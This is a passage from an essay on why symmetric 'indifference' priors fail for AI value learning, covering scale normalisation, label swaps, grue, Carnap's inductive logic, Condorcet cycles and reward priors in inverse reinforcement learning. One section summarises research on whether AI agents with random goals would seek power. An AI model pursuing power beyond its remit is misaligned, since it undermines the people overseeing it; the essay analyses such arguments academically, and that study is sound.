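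The space left for k to cover is large. Skalse and Abate describe the distinct preferences over a finite set of choices as the surface of a sphere, plus one point for an agent who is indifferent to everything. With n outcomes this surface has n − 2 dimensions, so a thousand outcomes leave 998. Shaping removes more parameters, one for each state, but reward functions also start with more. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 400 parameters, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Even after we remove both shaping and the freedom to move reward between next states, 30 dimensions remain, and dividing out the scale leaves 29.

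### A circle of preferences

We can see what choosing k involves in the case of three outcomes, where the sphere is a circle. Three lines through the centre mark the ties (A = B, B = C and A = C) and cut the circle into six 60° arcs, one for each ranking. In order around the circle, the rankings are ABC, BAC, BCA, CBA, CAB and ACB. The position within the ABC arc determines the user's p, which is how far B lies along the way from C to A. It runs from 0 at one end of the arc to 1 at the other.

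Putting 1/6 on each arc, as the value learner did in the first example, doesn't determine the distribution inside each arc. Suppose a designer draws the three numbers independently from the same distribution. If p is below 0.1, the user would give up $100 for a 10% chance of her child's recovery. Given the ranking ABC, the probability of this is 10% with a flat distribution, 8.7% with a bell curve, and 18% with an exponential distribution, where large numbers are rarer than small ones. All three distributions give every ranking a probability of 1/6, and all three are consistent with affine symmetry.

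The obvious remedy, spreading probability evenly round the whole circle as the bell curve does, assumes that users with different preferences are equally probable, which is what needed an argument. An even spread requires the prior to stay the same under rotation, and rotations change preferences. A 60° turn takes a user who ranks her child's recovery above $100 to one who ranks the $100 higher, and a half turn reverses every preference she has.

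Rotation also assumes a way to measure distance between value functions. The even spread above comes from squaring the differences in A, B and C and counting the three squares equally. If the square for A counts double, the two rankings with A in the middle take up arcs of about 70.5° each and the other four about 54.7° each, so an "even" spread gives them probabilities of about 19.6% and 15.2% each. Someone might count A double because a child's health matters more than money or pebbles, but that is a moral opinion, and counting the squares equally is also a choice, although it is easier to overlook.

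Skalse and Abate construct a family of distances that respect preferences. Each distance is built by removing the differences that don't matter in a given environment, then dividing by the size of what remains. Any standard measure of size will do, and the resulting distances agree with one another up to constant factors. That is enough for their purpose, which is to bound how much an agent can lose by maximising the wrong reward function, but it doesn't fix a prior, because two distances that agree only up to a constant factor can assign different lengths to the same arc.

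### Probability and scale

Suppose someone has nevertheless settled on a probability for each candidate. A value learner adds up the candidates' scores, weighted by probability, and for any positive number a,

p × u = (pa) × (u/a)

Doubling a candidate value function's numbers, which was supposed to change nothing, therefore has the same effect on decisions as doubling its probability and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1.

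Armstrong's agent gave probability 1/2 to each of two value functions, one counting cakes and the other counting deaths. It chose three deaths over a cake because their expected values were 1.5 and 0.5. Dividing the second function by ten doesn't change how it ranks gambles, but it lowers the expected value of three deaths to 0.15, so the agent bakes the cake even though its probabilities are still 1/2 and 1/2.

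More evidence doesn't separate the two factors, because Bayes' rule multiplies each p by a likelihood and leaves the scale unchanged. Any imbalance the scales introduced at the start therefore stays in the products. The probabilities have a meaning of their own, since the system can use them to predict what the user will choose. But giving the candidates equal probability doesn't determine what the system should do until someone fixes the scales. The user's preferences can't fix them, because she has only one set of values, and none of her choices compares a unit of value under one candidate with a unit under another.

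In Ramachandran and Amir's model, an expert errs less often when more is at stake, so we can infer from her error rates how large the differences in reward are. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a known reliability, such behaviour determines the scale of the rewards. If the reliability is unknown, the scale is too, because doubling every reward and halving the reliability parameter predicts the same behaviour. A designer can give all candidates a common scale by setting one reliability for all of them, but then a careful person counts as having stronger preferences than a careless one with the same values.

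Suppose a system gives probability 1/2 to each of two candidates over four outcomes:

- u₁ = (1, 0.1, 0, 0)
- u₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0)

Both run from 0 to 1, so their ranges are already equal. The first outcome scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 and the second scores 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55, so the second ranks higher.

We could instead equalise the variances by dividing each candidate by its standard deviation, about 0.42 for u₁ and 0.5 for u₂. The first outcome then scores about 1.19 and the second about 1.12, so the first wins, even though the preferences and probabilities haven't changed.

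If we keep both candidates on the scale from 0 to 1, the first outcome wins whenever u₁ has a probability above 10/19, or about 52.6%. Other rules for setting the scale can therefore be expressed as a probability for u₁ on that scale:

| What the rule equalises | Equivalent probability of u₁ | Winning outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum minus mean | 40.8% | second |
| Maximum minus minimum (range) | 50.0% | second |
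| Variance | 54.3% | first |
| Mean difference between two outcomes | 56.3% | first |
| Mean distance from the median | 64.5% | first |
| Mean minus minimum | 64.5% | first |

### Giving each theory an equal say

These rules come from the literature on moral uncertainty, which is about how to act when one is unsure which of several candidate moral theories is right. A common proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, the probability-weighted average of how strongly each theory favours an option. This rule has the same form as the value learner's rule and the same difficulty. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) notes that the proposal assumes all the theories share one numerical scale, and makes the same assumption while looking for alternatives.

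In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) give the fullest defence of a particular rule. They start from the idea that equally probable theories should have equal influence on decisions, and tentatively conclude that equal variance captures this best.

Their case against equal ranges is persuasive. Sophie is 99% sure of a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives 1% to a theory on which nearly every act is either permitted or absolutely wrong, and lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer is at the door, and she could save her family by lying. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and would have to even if she gave the second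 theory only 0.000001%. Equalising variances reduces this effect, because a theory that sorts acts into two clusters has a large variance for its range and so must be scaled down. In the example above, u₂ shrinks relative to u₁ for the same reason.

One of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' two formal arguments measures a theory's influence by its distance from a theory that values all options equally. If distance is ordinary straight-line distance, equal influence requires equal variance. If it is the sum of the absolute differences, equal influence requires equal mean distance from the median, and if it is only the largest difference, equal ranges. They grant that straight-line distance is "not obviously correct for this space", but mention in its favour that it is the only distance in this family that treats all directions equally. This is the same rotational symmetry as in the circle example,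 and it needs justification here as much as it did there.

Variance also depends on how much each option counts. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose weighting options by the decision-maker's most basic prior over them, so their rule for setting scales requires a prior of its own. Armstrong shows in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that adding an exact copy of an option can change the result of every rule he considers except equal ranges. In the four-outcome example, listing the first outcome twice reverses the verdict under equal variances, so the second outcome wins by about 1.13 to 1.05. Armstrong also worries that irrelevant details, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal, can split one situation into several and shift the variances. He judged that the search for a clearly superior rule had failed.

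Equalising only over the options at hand avoids having to weight all possible options, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any method that does this can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose three of the six rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, each have probability 1/3, and two outcomes are offered at a time. Every rule in the table then makes the gap between the two outcomes equally large for each candidate, so the choice becomes a majority vote. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one.

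Sequences of choices cause more trouble for variance normalisation. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that it can prescribe a series of choices with lower expected value than the opposite series, according to every theory the person gives any credence to. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies the rule to agents that act over many steps. Earlier work hadn't addressed which variance to equalise in this setting, so the paper uses the variance of the expected future reward across actions, averaged over time steps.

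A more cautious approach is to compare candidates only where they have something in common. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, thinks the general methods have apparently fatal flaws, and looks instead for classes of theories whose shared principles are strong enough to support a comparison. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested giving $1 the same value under every theory, but admitted that this could go badly wrong for theories on which dollars hardly matter. A value learner that must allow for every logically possible preference will have to consider many such candidates, and others that share no principle at all.

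In their other formal argument, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat theories as voters. They consider how much a tiny increase in a theory's probability would improve the expected decision by that theory's own standard, given ignorance about how the rest of the probability is divided. If this improvement must be equal for every theory, the theories' variances must be equal. To make "ignorance" precise, they assume a prior over value functions under which shuffling the labels of the options changes no probability. Because the argument assumes such a prior, it can't justify one, so the label symmetry needs separate support.

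## Can outcomes swap labels without changing the problem?

Rescaling a value function doesn't change which user it describes, so it gives no reason to weight one kind of user against another. Swapping labels, however, can produce a value function that describes a different user. Suppose a value function assigns 1,000 to the child's recovery (A), 1 to the $100 (B) and 0 to the pebble's moving (C). Swapping the numbers for A and B describes a person who would much rather have $100 than see her child recover. If the system's information stayed the same under this swap, Jaynes's requirement would make these two people equally probable.

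Three outcomes can swap labels in six ways, counting the one that leaves every label in place. These permutations can turn any strict ranking into any other, so a prior that stays the same under all six gives each ranking a probability of 1/6. This prior led the value learner to conclude that its user probably preferred $100 to her child's recovery. Permutations don't determine how strong her preferences are. They change which outcome comes first, second and third, but not how far the second lies between the other two, so the flat, bell-shaped and exponential distributions in the circle example all stay the same under them. A rule that fixed the probabilities of the rankings would still be useful, provided that swapping labels leaves the system's information unchanged.

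### A coin with three results

Suppose we know only that a tossed coin can land heads or tails. Swapping the two labels doesn't change what we know, so each result gets probability 1/2. But a real coin can also land on its edge. If we could swap all three labels just as freely, each result would get probability 1/3, and we should expect one toss in three to land on its edge.

Nobody expects a coin to land on its side as often as on heads or tails, because we know that "side" refers to a narrow strip and that the chance of landing on it depends on the coin's thickness relative to its diameter. But someone who knew only that a sealed device shows X, Y or Z would be right to assign a probability of 1/3 to each.

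We can still swap heads and tails despite what we know about rims, so P(heads) = P(tails). If the coin lands on its rim with probability q, heads and tails each have probability (1 − q)/2. This symmetry allows any q from 0 to 1, so we need to know more about coins to choose a value.

Only some of the user's outcomes can swap labels. If the pebble could move a metre north or a metre south, we would probably know nothing that favoured either, so we could exchange "north" and "south". We can't exchange "child" and "pebble" in the same way, and the symmetry between north and south has no bearing on whether the user prefers her child's recovery to $100.

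### When two descriptions differ only in notation

Norton gives a test for such swaps. Two descriptions are symmetric if they cover exactly the same possibilities and swapping certain terms turns each into the other. For example, swapping "even" and "odd" turns "each even is the average of two odds" into "each odd is the average of two evens." Any feature of one description has a counterpart in the other, so no feature could justify a difference in belief. For a finite list of outcomes, such swaps lead to equal probabilities, as they did for the four drawers.

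We can follow the argument with two outcomes. Give the money the new name A′ and the recovery the new name B′.

1. "A ranks above B" and "B′ ranks above A′" are the same claim, so they have the same probability.
2. If the system knows exactly the same things about A′ and B′ as it knew about A and B, then "B′ ranks above A′" is as probable as "B ranks above A".
3. So A is as likely to rank above B as below it, and each has a probability of 1/2.

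Step 1 holds for any change of names. Step 2 holds only if the old and new descriptions differ in nothing but the primes, and whether they do depends on how much the descriptions include. "The user ranks her child's recovery above $100, or $100 above her child's recovery" passes Norton's test, because swapping the two phrases gives the same pair of possibilities. But suppose the system's information also includes the fact that many parents would spend their savings on a sick child's recovery. Swapping the phrases now produces the absurd claim that many parents would spend their savings on $100, so the descriptions are no longer symmetric. The information a system learns from human writing includes thousands of facts like this.

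A defender of the symmetry could answer that many differences are irrelevant. Unlike a recovery, $100 can be divided into a hundred equal parts, but that gives no reason to think the user prefers either. Perhaps a system with plenty of information about physics and none about people could ignore all such differences and go back to 1/2. That might be sensible, but it would rely on the judgment that the differences don't matter, which is the kind of judgment Jaynes wanted to replace.

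### Goals drawn at random

Researchers do use permutation-symmetric distributions over value functions, but for another purpose. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines the claim that power is useful for such a wide range of final goals that an AI agent whose goals we don't know would probably seek it. To make the claim precise, he defines a "randomly generated" utility function. It assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each of finitely many outcomes, of which there are at least three, and it comes from a distribution that meets these conditions:

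- The distribution is *symmetric*: any assignment of numbers to outcomes is exactly as likely as any rearrangement of the same numbers among the outcomes.
- It is *regular*: if we picture each utility function as a point in a cube with one dimension per outcome, every region with some volume has some probability.
- It is *almost surely non-uniform*: the functions that give every outcome the same number have a total probability of zero. An agent with such a function would in effect have no goals.

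Tarsney deliberately assumes nothing more, so the distribution needn't be flat and the numbers for different outcomes needn't be independent. He proves from these conditions, for example, that a random agent is more likely to take one path than another if the first leaves open every gamble the second does, and more.

Many distributions meet the conditions, and they can disagree about what an agent will do. Tarsney proves this with an example, given here with three outcomes. An agent can either rule out one outcome of its choice and face an even chance of the other two, or raise one outcome's probability to 3/5 and leave the others with 1/5 each. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 prefers the first option, which has an expected value of 1, to the second, which has 4/5. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 prefers the second option, because it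 expects 3/5 from it and 1/2 from the first. A distribution can meet all the conditions with nearly all its weight close to agents of the first kind, or close to agents of the second, so the conditions don't determine which option a random agent will probably take. Tarsney concludes that predicting this can require fairly substantive information about where the agent's goals come from.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use random rewards to measure how goal-directed a policy is. They draw each reward independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, find a policy that is optimal for those rewards, and ask how much more often a given policy arises this way than by picking actions at random. They also try drawing rewards for only some randomly chosen transitions between states, because otherwise a convoluted reward function might explain almost any behaviour.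 Both methods treat all transitions alike, so symmetry can't justify choosing one over the other.

There is disagreement about what arguments of this kind show about real AI agents. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some goals are useful for most purposes but doesn't think power is among them, and Thorstad argues that the existing theorems about reinforcement learning don't support the conclusions people have drawn from them. Tarsney replies with theorems that need fewer assumptions, but says he hasn't argued that the goals of future AI agents will be random or nearly random.

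Whoever is right about AI agents, the distribution is a poor model of human values. Tarsney leaves out what is known about particular goals to see what follows from rationality alone, but a value learner needs that knowledge to serve its user. A value learner also has to act on a particular distribution, while Tarsney never has to choose one because his positive theorems hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

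### A system that sees only tokens

Designers could restore the symmetry by hiding what the three outcomes are and calling them only o₁, o₂ and o₃. Renumbering the outcomes would then leave the system's problem unchanged, so 1/6 for each ranking would be the right prior.

Even the strange inference in the first example can be reasonable. Suppose we know nothing about three runners except that the second is faster than the third. Only the second is known to be faster than somebody, so a probability of 2/3 that the second is also faster than the first seems about right. The value learner reached 2/3 by the same arithmetic, and its answer was absurd only because the outcomes had labels. The system mistakenly reasoned as if it knew nothing about the outcomes, even though it could read the words "sick child".

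A system that knows outcomes only as labels can't help the user. To act, it has to know that fetching the medicine leads to o₁ and that selling the old bicycle leads to o₂, and it can't know this without learning a good deal about both outcomes. Once it has learned that o₁ happens to a small human in the next room and o₃ happens on a beach, swapping the two labels changes what it knows. The designers can still order it to keep the equal weights, but those weights then come from their order rather than from the system's ignorance.

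The prior over bare tokens may not concern human values at all. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that two perfectly symmetric descriptions can describe different situations only if facts outside the descriptions distinguish them. In Newton's theory of gravity, adding the same constant to the potential everywhere changes the numbers but not the field. With bare tokens, "the user likes o₁ best" and "the user likes o₂ best" both describe somebody who has one favourite among three things. They describe different people only if something ties each token to a particular thing in the world, and the designers have hidden that information.

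### Jaynes's pre-prior

Jaynes called a purely symmetric distribution a "pre-prior" and didn't expect anyone to act on it. He granted that it doesn't strictly represent any realistic state of knowledge. He used it as a baseline for the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that departs least from the baseline while agreeing with whatever information we have.

Suppose we give the value learner the added fact that 98.5% of users rank their child's recovery above $100. With equal weights as the baseline, maximum entropy divides 0.985 equally among the three orders that put A above B (ABC, ACB and CAB) and 0.015 equally among the other three. If the user then chooses $100 over having the pebble move, the probability that she prefers her child's recovery to $100 falls only from 98.5% to 97.0%. Without the added fact, the same choice lowered it from 1/2 to 1/3.

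The improvement comes entirely from the figure of 98.5%, and the equal weights still affect the result wherever nobody has supplied a figure. The order CAB has almost a third of the probability, so before the user made any choice, the system assigned a 34% chance to her ranking the pebble's moving above her child's recovery. Her choice of the $100 happens to cut this to 1.5%, but designers can't rely on users always making a choice that helps. A thousand outcomes make almost half a million pairs, and any of them could contain a similar mistake.

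The added information also has to be what Jaynes calls "testable", meaning that some procedure can determine whether any proposed prior agrees with it. If θ is an unknown number, the statement that θ has at least a 90% probability of being above 10 is testable. Jaynes contrasts this with a report that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that θ might be above 100. We may respect Jones's judgment, but no known method turns his reaction into a prior. "Parents love their children" is closer to the report about Jones, because someone would first have to use an opinion about parents to translate it into a statement about the probabilities of value functions.

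### Can the label count as evidence?

The system could also bring in the labels through Bayes' rule, by starting with bare tokens and a symmetric prior and then treating "o₁ is the child's recovery" as its first piece of evidence. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap defended symmetry similarly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he required symmetry only of an initial function, which measures how credible claims are before any evidence. He accepted that a person's actual degrees of belief could lack symmetry and still be rational.

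But evidence can change the probabilities only through a likelihood. Suppose the system learns that o₁ is the child's recovery and o₂ is the $100. To raise the probability that the user prefers o₁ from 1/2 to 0.985, this pairing of labels and tokens must be about 66 times as probable if she prefers o₁ as if she prefers o₂. The tokens don't supply this ratio. If the system is also indifferent about which label goes with the outcome she likes better, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1/2. A designer who enters 66 has expressed a view about parents and children, just as the designer who gave 0.49 each to ABC and ACB did.

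In *Not Enough There There*, Titelbaum (2010) proves a general result of this kind. Evidence often favours one hypothesis over another without proving or refuting either. If we draw a number from 1 to 10 at random, evidence that it lies between 1 and 5 favours the hypothesis that it is odd over the hypothesis that it lies between 4 and 7. Titelbaum asks whether a rule for such judgments could treat all properties alike. Under such a rule, evidence would favour neither hypothesis if exchanging some terms turned each hypothesis into the other and left the evidence unchanged.

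Titelbaum then takes any evidence and any two hypotheses that have no special logical connections, and constructs a language in which such an exchange exists. The language can express all three, so nobody can dismiss it as too crude. A rule that treats all properties alike would therefore favour neither hypothesis in any such case. A useful rule must treat some properties as special before any evidence arrives. The value learner would already have to treat "is a child's recovery" as the sort of property that bears on how much people want an outcome. The label can then count as evidence, but the system no longer treats the labels alike.

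One possible solution is that people can know which properties are special without evidence. That would help someone who wants an objective prior over values, but the prior would then depend on this knowledge, and indifference would contribute little. Titelbaum instead suggests giving up the idea that evidence favours hypotheses independently of who is assessing it, except where logic settles the matter. Two engineers with the same information could then disagree without either having made a mistake.

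### Grue emeralds and similar colours

Titelbaum's result generalises a puzzle from the 1950s, in which the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time t, or if it is blue and no one examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. If these emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, we have as much reason to expect emeralds first examined after t to be blue as to be green.

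Whether "grue" or "green" mentions a time depends on which words a speaker starts with, so this difference is no reason to reject "grue". Goodman also defined "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so her definition of "green" would mention a time.

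A permutation-symmetric prior creates the same puzzle about values. Suppose one parent always prefers a child's recovery to a pebble's moving, while another prefers the recovery until the end of 2030 and the pebble's moving afterwards. If we list the outcomes before and after that date separately, swapping the labels of the two later outcomes turns the first parent's value function into the second's. The prior must therefore give both value functions the same weight, and no choice between the earlier outcomes can distinguish them.

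Norton replies to Goodman that "green" and "grue" are perfectly symmetric only in contrived settings, such as a world with emeralds and hardly any other facts. Ordinarily, other facts distinguish the two, and induction can use them. What we know about how parents' feelings change over the years would likewise count against the parent who switches to pebbles. Titelbaum's argument raises the question of why those facts count against the switch rather than for it. On either view, rejecting the switch means treating recoveries and pebbles differently.

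Carnap's own work moved away from symmetry between descriptions. He began with symmetry between individual things, which the logician W. E. Johnson had already proposed in 1924 as the "permutation postulate". If a and b have turned out to be blue, then c and d must be equally likely to be blue, since the evidence doesn't mention either. This is hard to dispute because "c" and "d" are only names and don't describe anything. Carnap didn't require this symmetry when people already know something distinctive about the things they have named.

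Colour words are descriptions, but his system of 1952 made them interchangeable too. If n_i of the n things seen so far have colour i, and there are k colours, the probability that the next thing has colour i is

(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ)

where λ sets how slowly experience overrides the equal starting weights. Take dark blue, light blue and yellow, with λ = 3. After one dark blue thing, the next is dark blue with probability 1/2, light blue with probability 1/4 and yellow with probability 1/4. The formula gives light blue no credit for resembling dark blue. Hesse, in *Analogy and Confirmation Theory*, argued that inductive reasoning about the real world has to include simple arguments from analogy, and that this system was too weak for them.

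In his last system, published after his death, Carnap placed attributes such as colours in a space with distances between them. He added a parameter for how wide a region each attribute covers and another for how similar two attributes are. Observing a dark blue thing could then raise the probability of light blue more than the probability of yellow. The colours were no longer symmetric, so Carnap had to describe how they are related before he could assign probabilities.

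A value learner could use the same idea. Evidence that the user cares about her child could then raise the probability that she cares about her niece, and raise it less for the pebble. But a designer first has to say which outcomes are close together. Physical similarity is a bad guide, because a child's recovery and the same child's death may differ by only a few milligrams of a drug, while the recoveries of two children in different countries may differ physically much more. To place the two recoveries close together and the death far away, the designer needs a view about what matters to people.

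## Does "equal probability for each candidate" depend on how candidates are counted?

Suppose a designer accepts the label swaps anyway and gives every ranking of the outcomes the same probability. The probabilities still depend on how she lists the outcomes. If she lists three, the child's recovery (A), the $100 (B) and the pebble's moving a metre (C), each has a 1/3 probability of being the user's favourite. But the pebble could move in many directions. If she lists the eight compass directions separately, there are ten outcomes, and A comes first with probability 1/10. The probability that some move of the pebble comes first rises from 1/3 to 8/10, although she has learned nothing new about the user or the beach.

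Some probabilities are the same under the longer list. A still ranks above B with probability 1/2, because equal weights on the rankings of ten outcomes give equal weights on the rankings of any three of them. The longer list causes problems when a question or a piece of evidence concerns the pebble's moves as a group.

The user's choice of $100 over having the pebble moved left the probability that she prefers A to B at 1/3. If the designer uses the longer list, and the user would take the money whichever way the pebble went, B beats eight outcomes instead of one. The prior probability that B ranks above all eight is 1/9, and the prior probability that A ranks first and B second among all ten is 1/10 × 1/9 = 1/90. The probability that she prefers A to B, given her choice, therefore falls to (1/90) / (1/9) = 1/10.

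Giving all eight moves the same number relies on the belief that users don't care about the direction. That is surely true of nearly every user, but Russell requires some probability for a user who does care.

Another reply treats "the pebble moves" as a gamble over directions, which the user values at the average of its eight numbers. Draw all ten numbers independently and evenly between 0 and 1. An average of eight numbers tends to land near the middle, so the pebble's moving comes first of the three with probability 26.0%, and A and B with 37.0% each. A prior that is symmetric over the ten outcomes is therefore lopsided over the original three. If the designer split all three outcomes into a million versions each, their averages would nearly always lie within 0.001 of 1/2. She would have started with no opinion about the user and ended up almost certain that the user hardly cares what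 happens. (The Cauchy distribution escapes this, because an average of independent Cauchy numbers has the same distribution as a single one. But it has no mean, so a system that acts on average scores can't use it.)

The designer could also fix the pebble's total probability of coming first at 1/3 and give each direction 1/24. Adding directions would then leave that total unchanged. But the ten outcomes would no longer be symmetric, and she would need a reason to give all the pebble's moves together as much weight as the recovery.

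### Counting voters or counting tallies

Voting theorists have used indifference over preferences for decades, often to calculate how likely it is that no option beats every other by a majority. This can happen with just three voters, if their rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the same cycle that three equally probable value functions with those rankings produced earlier. This is known as Condorcet's paradox.

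Its probability depends on which electorates are likely. Under "impartial culture", each voter's ranking is an independent draw in which all six rankings are equally likely. Under "impartial anonymous culture", only the tally matters, meaning how many voters hold each ranking, and all tallies are equally likely. A third model also ignores the names of the options, so that two tallies count as one case if renaming the options turns one into the other. With three voters, we can count the cases by hand:

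| What counts as one case | Cases | Cycles | Probability of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ranking for each named voter | 216 | 12 | 5.6% |
| A tally | 56 | 2 | 3.6% |
| A tally, ignoring the options' names | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Three voters can hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, one each, in six ways, but they can all hold ABC in only one way. The first model therefore makes the cyclic tally six times as probable as the unanimous one, while the second makes the two tallies equally probable.

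With many voters, the third model agrees with the second, but the first two still differ. Under impartial culture, each ranking gets close to a sixth of the votes, so all three pairwise contests are nearly tied and chance decides them. There are eight ways for three contests to come out, and two of them are cycles, so the probability would be 1/4 if the contests were independent. They aren't, because a voter who puts A above B puts B above C only one time in three. That gives the margins of A over B and of B over C a correlation of −1/3, and the same holds for the other pairs of margins in the cycle. In the limit, the probability of a cycle is

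1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088

*Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) gives a formula for any number of options. With three options and an odd number of voters, the exact probability is close to the limit even in small electorates.

Wilson and Pritchard (2012), in *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis*, use volumes to calculate probabilities under impartial anonymous culture. The six rankings' vote shares can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the possible results fill a five-dimensional region with a volume of 1/120. The results in which A beats both B and C have a volume of 1/384. A therefore wins with probability 120/384 = 5/16, as do B and C, which leaves 1/16, or 6.25%, for a cycle.

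The second figure is lower because near-ties are rarer under impartial anonymous culture. In an electorate of a million, impartial culture makes it practically certain that each ranking has between 16.4% and 17.0% of the vote. Impartial anonymous culture gives a 1 in 32 chance that more than half the voters share the ranking ABC, and such a majority rules out a cycle. Impartial anonymous culture is Carnap's formula with k = 6 and λ = 6. After one voter turns out to hold ABC, the next holds it with probability 2/7, whereas under impartial culture the probability stays at 1/6 however many people have voted for ABC.

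Both models stay the same if we swap the names of the options or of the voters. Impartial culture also stays the same if we swap the options' names on only one voter's ballot. Whether this last swap leaves our problem unchanged depends on whether we think people's preferences have anything in common, which the principle of indifference doesn't determine. The same choice would also arise for a value learner that serves many users.

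Neither model fits real elections well. In *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) complain that textbooks keep repeating results from impartial culture even though researchers widely acknowledge that it is unrealistic. They prove that, with three options and a very large electorate, no distribution of rankings makes a cycle more likely than impartial culture does, unless the distribution's own majorities already form a cycle. If the underlying population has no cycle and even one pair of options isn't exactly tied in it, the probability of a cycle goes to zero as the electorate grows.

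Jones and colleagues ran simulations in which voters could rank options equally, which raises the number of possible rankings of three options from 6 to 13. With all 13 rankings equally likely and about a million voters, the probability of a cycle was 5.6%.

*On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) found no robust evidence of a cycle in any of 253 electoral polls from 59 countries. Even with only three options in every election, impartial culture would predict about 22 cycles, and impartial anonymous culture about 16.

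Impartial culture is still useful as a worst case, since a problem that is rare even there is probably rarer in practice. But for this question it is an extreme assumption about voters, even though giving each ranking the same probability looks neutral.

### Even over rewards, uneven over policies

Reward learning has its own version of the problem, because a system can be indifferent between reward functions or between the ways of behaving that they lead to. Suppose a commuter can eat at the station, for a reward of r₁, or walk to a square with two restaurants, for a reward of r₂ or r₃. The three rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, the walk itself has no reward, and later rewards count in full. A policy specifies what she would do in every situation, including those she never reaches, so she has four:

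| Policy | Best when | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Eat at the station (would choose r₂ on the square) | r₁ > r₂ > r₃ | 1/6 |
| Eat at the station (would choose r₃ on the square) | r₁ > r₃ > r₂ | 1/6 |
| Walk and choose r₂ | r₂ is largest | 1/3 |
| Walk and choose r₃ | r₃ is largest | 1/3 |

Treating the rewards alike therefore gives a probability of 2/3 that the commuter walks, while giving each policy a probability of 1/4 makes it 1/2. Walking is more likely under the first prior because it leaves two restaurants to choose from. Tarsney's theorems about power describe this kind of advantage.

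The first prior, which is the standard one, treats the rewards as independent draws from the same distribution. Ramachandran and Amir appeal to maximum entropy to argue that one may do this without other information. They suggest a uniform distribution, which needs a lowest and a highest reward. An engineer who doesn't want to choose these limits can try an improper prior that is flat over all numbers. If the limits are −1 and 1, the possible reward functions fill a hypercube, a cube with one dimension for each reward.

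*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies a system that observes an expert in one environment and then has to act in another. The reward functions that fit the expert's behaviour can imply different behaviour in the new environment. Lazzati and Metelli want to average over these functions using weights that add no information. The improper prior fails because the reward functions that fit form an infinite region, so the average diverges. The flat prior on the hypercube avoids that problem, but they prove that it favours some policies over others.

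Their proof uses two states with two actions each. In the first state, one action stays there and the other moves to the second state, where both actions stay. This gives four rewards, each between −1 and 1, so the hypercube has a volume of 2⁴ = 16, and an even split would give each of the four policies a volume of 4. Lazzati and Metelli let the discount factor approach 1, which makes the one-off reward for moving negligible. Consider the policy that stays in the first state and would take the first action in the second. It is best exactly when

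r₁₁ ≥ r₂₁ ≥ r₂₂

where r₁₁ is the reward for staying in the first state, and r₂₁ and r₂₂ are the rewards for the two actions in the second. This region has a volume of 8/3, which is 1/6 of the hypercube. The commuter's station policies had the same probability, since the patient expert also compares one reward with the better of two others. If the expert cared only about the next reward, each policy would have probability 1/4. So the same flat prior is even or uneven depending on how patient the expert is.

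The unevenness can be more extreme when rewards depend only on the state, as they do in Ramachandran and Amir's model. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with two states, in each of which the expert can stay or cross to the other. Always crossing and always staying are each best only if the two states have exactly the same reward, which has probability zero under the flat prior. The other two policies, which settle in the first or the second state, each have probability 1/2 of being best. A prior over such rewards can make the four policies equally probable only if it gives some probability to exact ties.

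### A prior that is even over policies

Lazzati and Metelli's remedy is to spread probability evenly over a different set of reward functions. Take any policy that fixes one action for each state. They describe a reward function that makes it best by two lists of numbers. The first contains the value V(s) of each state s, which is the total discounted reward the policy earns from there. The second contains the loss from each rejected action, which is how much total reward the expert would give up by taking that action once. If action a leads from state s to state s′, its reward is

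r(s, a) = V(s) − γV(s′) − loss

where γ is the discount factor and the loss is zero for the policy's own action.

They limit the values and losses instead of the rewards. Converting values and losses into rewards multiplies every volume by a factor that depends on the policy, so they adjust the limits on the values to cancel it. Each policy then has a volume of

(2C₁)^S × C₂^(S(A−1))

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions in each, and C₁ and C₂ set the limits on values and losses. Nothing in this expression depends on the policy. Drawing a reward function from the new prior amounts to picking a policy with equal chances for each, and then picking the values and losses evenly within their limits.

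If we apply this to the commuter and give the walk its own reward, she now walks with probability 1/2. But the values of the station and the square are independent under this prior, so by the formula above, the reward for walking must fall as the value of the square rises. This means that the better the food on the square, the more unpleasant the walk tends to be, and I can't think of a reason to expect that.

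Lazzati and Metelli call their prior a mathematical tool and state that they don't assume the expert's rewards come from it. The earlier *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) also infers rewards through a prior over policies, but that prior explicitly encodes the designer's "biases towards specific policy types".

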